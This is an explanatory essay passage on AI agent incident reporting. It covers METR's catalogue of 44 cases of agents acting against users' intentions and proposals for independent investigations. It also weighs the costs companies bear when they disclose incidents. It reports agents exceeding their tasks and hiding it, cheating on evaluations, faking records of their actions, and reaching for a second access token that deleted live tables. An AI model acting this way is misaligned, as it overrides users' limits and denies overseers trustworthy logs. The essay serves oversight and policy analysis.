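METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has a narrower scope than the AI Incident Database. It lists 44 cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. The cases were collected for METR's May 2026 report on the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR scores each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how hard it tried to hide this. In 25 cases the agent did both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

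The collection is weak evidence of which company's agents misbehave most. METR found 18 of the 44 incidents in its own evaluations, 21 in documents published by Anthropic and three in documents published by OpenAI. The companies in the assessment shared only two more, anonymously. Anthropic's documents account for almost half the collection, but a company that publishes more about its failures will appear more often. The 44 incidents also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because METR selected the most interesting cases from its evaluations, in which it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating.

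Overseers also shouldn't assume that such a collection shows the worst that can happen. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. But it warned that companies might have missed or not disclosed much more severe incidents. An overseer who remembered only the reassuring conclusion from May would have been relying on an outdated belief after July, when agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face and some of them tried out ways to fake the records of their actions. By October, METR was urging companies to treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security, according to its *Updates*.

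Some incidents seem to have stayed inside companies. CNAS (2026), a national security research organisation, quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while". It is unclear from one employee's remark how many there were or how serious they were.

In response to the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agent deceived anyone and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular parts of the agent's training and judge whether the company's planned fix would address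 the cause.

This would require much more access than outside investigators have usually had. METR wants them to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, researchers would remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower investigation first. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had far less time and access.

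Rerunning the model would be the most useful part of an investigation for most overseers. If investigators found that an agent looks for another access token whenever a system rejects the one it has, its overseers would know when to intervene, even if nobody could explain how training had produced that behavior. Developers would benefit more from tracing the cause in the training data, because they can change that data.

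Others argue that access to evidence should not depend on a company's consent. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who compared OpenAI's limits on the investigation to an aircraft manufacturer restricting a crash inquiry. Fortune calls for a regulator that can force companies to hand over evidence. Arnold and Llerena, quoted by Common Dreams, want a federal body modelled on the NTSB, with experts and the power to demand documents and testimony. Such a body could find out more than a database that relies on the press, but it would still need something like *CALLBACK* to get its findings to overseers.

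### What disclosure costs, and who pays

Companies have real reasons not to publish everything about an incident. Logs can contain customers' private information, and a detailed account of an attack such as EchoLeak could help someone repeat it before every user is protected. Ezell and colleagues write that uncertainty about liability also discourages companies from documenting incidents and sharing what they find. For example, customers who sue a company could use its written record that staff ignored two warnings.

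The company that discloses an incident bears these costs, but most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same agent, and each has 20 tasks a year in which a system rejects the agent's credential. If 7.8% of those tasks end in a wrong deletion, as estimated earlier, the companies will suffer about 1,560 wrong deletions a year. A warning that led a tenth of the companies to remove the permission would prevent about 156 of them, saving $1.56 million at $10,000 each. The company that wrote the warning would gain almost none of this, so it might reasonably stay silent even if publishing would expose it to only $50,000 in legal costs.

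Voluntary sharing can reduce the problem if companies trust the recipients. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing, Incident Reporting, Incident Response* (2026) distinguishes such sharing from formal incident reporting. The forum, an association of leading AI developers, suggests that a developer could informally brief a government agency about a new threat, with both sides agreeing on what is useful to share. Such briefings may encourage frankness, but they don't include engineers who only use the developer's agent.

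A company has more reason to keep an investigator's evidence secret than the lesson an overseer needs. Investigators might need the prompts, the customer's data and access to the model to explain the deletion fully, and a company could reasonably insist on sharing these only in confidence. To prevent a repeat, other engineers mainly need to know that an agent used a second token after a system rejected the first, and that the second token could delete live tables. A company can publish those facts without naming the customer or releasing the log.

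Some lessons are dangerous to publish even in this form, because anyone who knows the trigger can use it to attack the system. In those cases, the vendor could first warn its customers privately and give them a fix, then publish the details once most had installed it. Software companies already handle many security flaws this way. The delay should have a fixed end date, since a company that can postpone publication indefinitely has little reason to publish.
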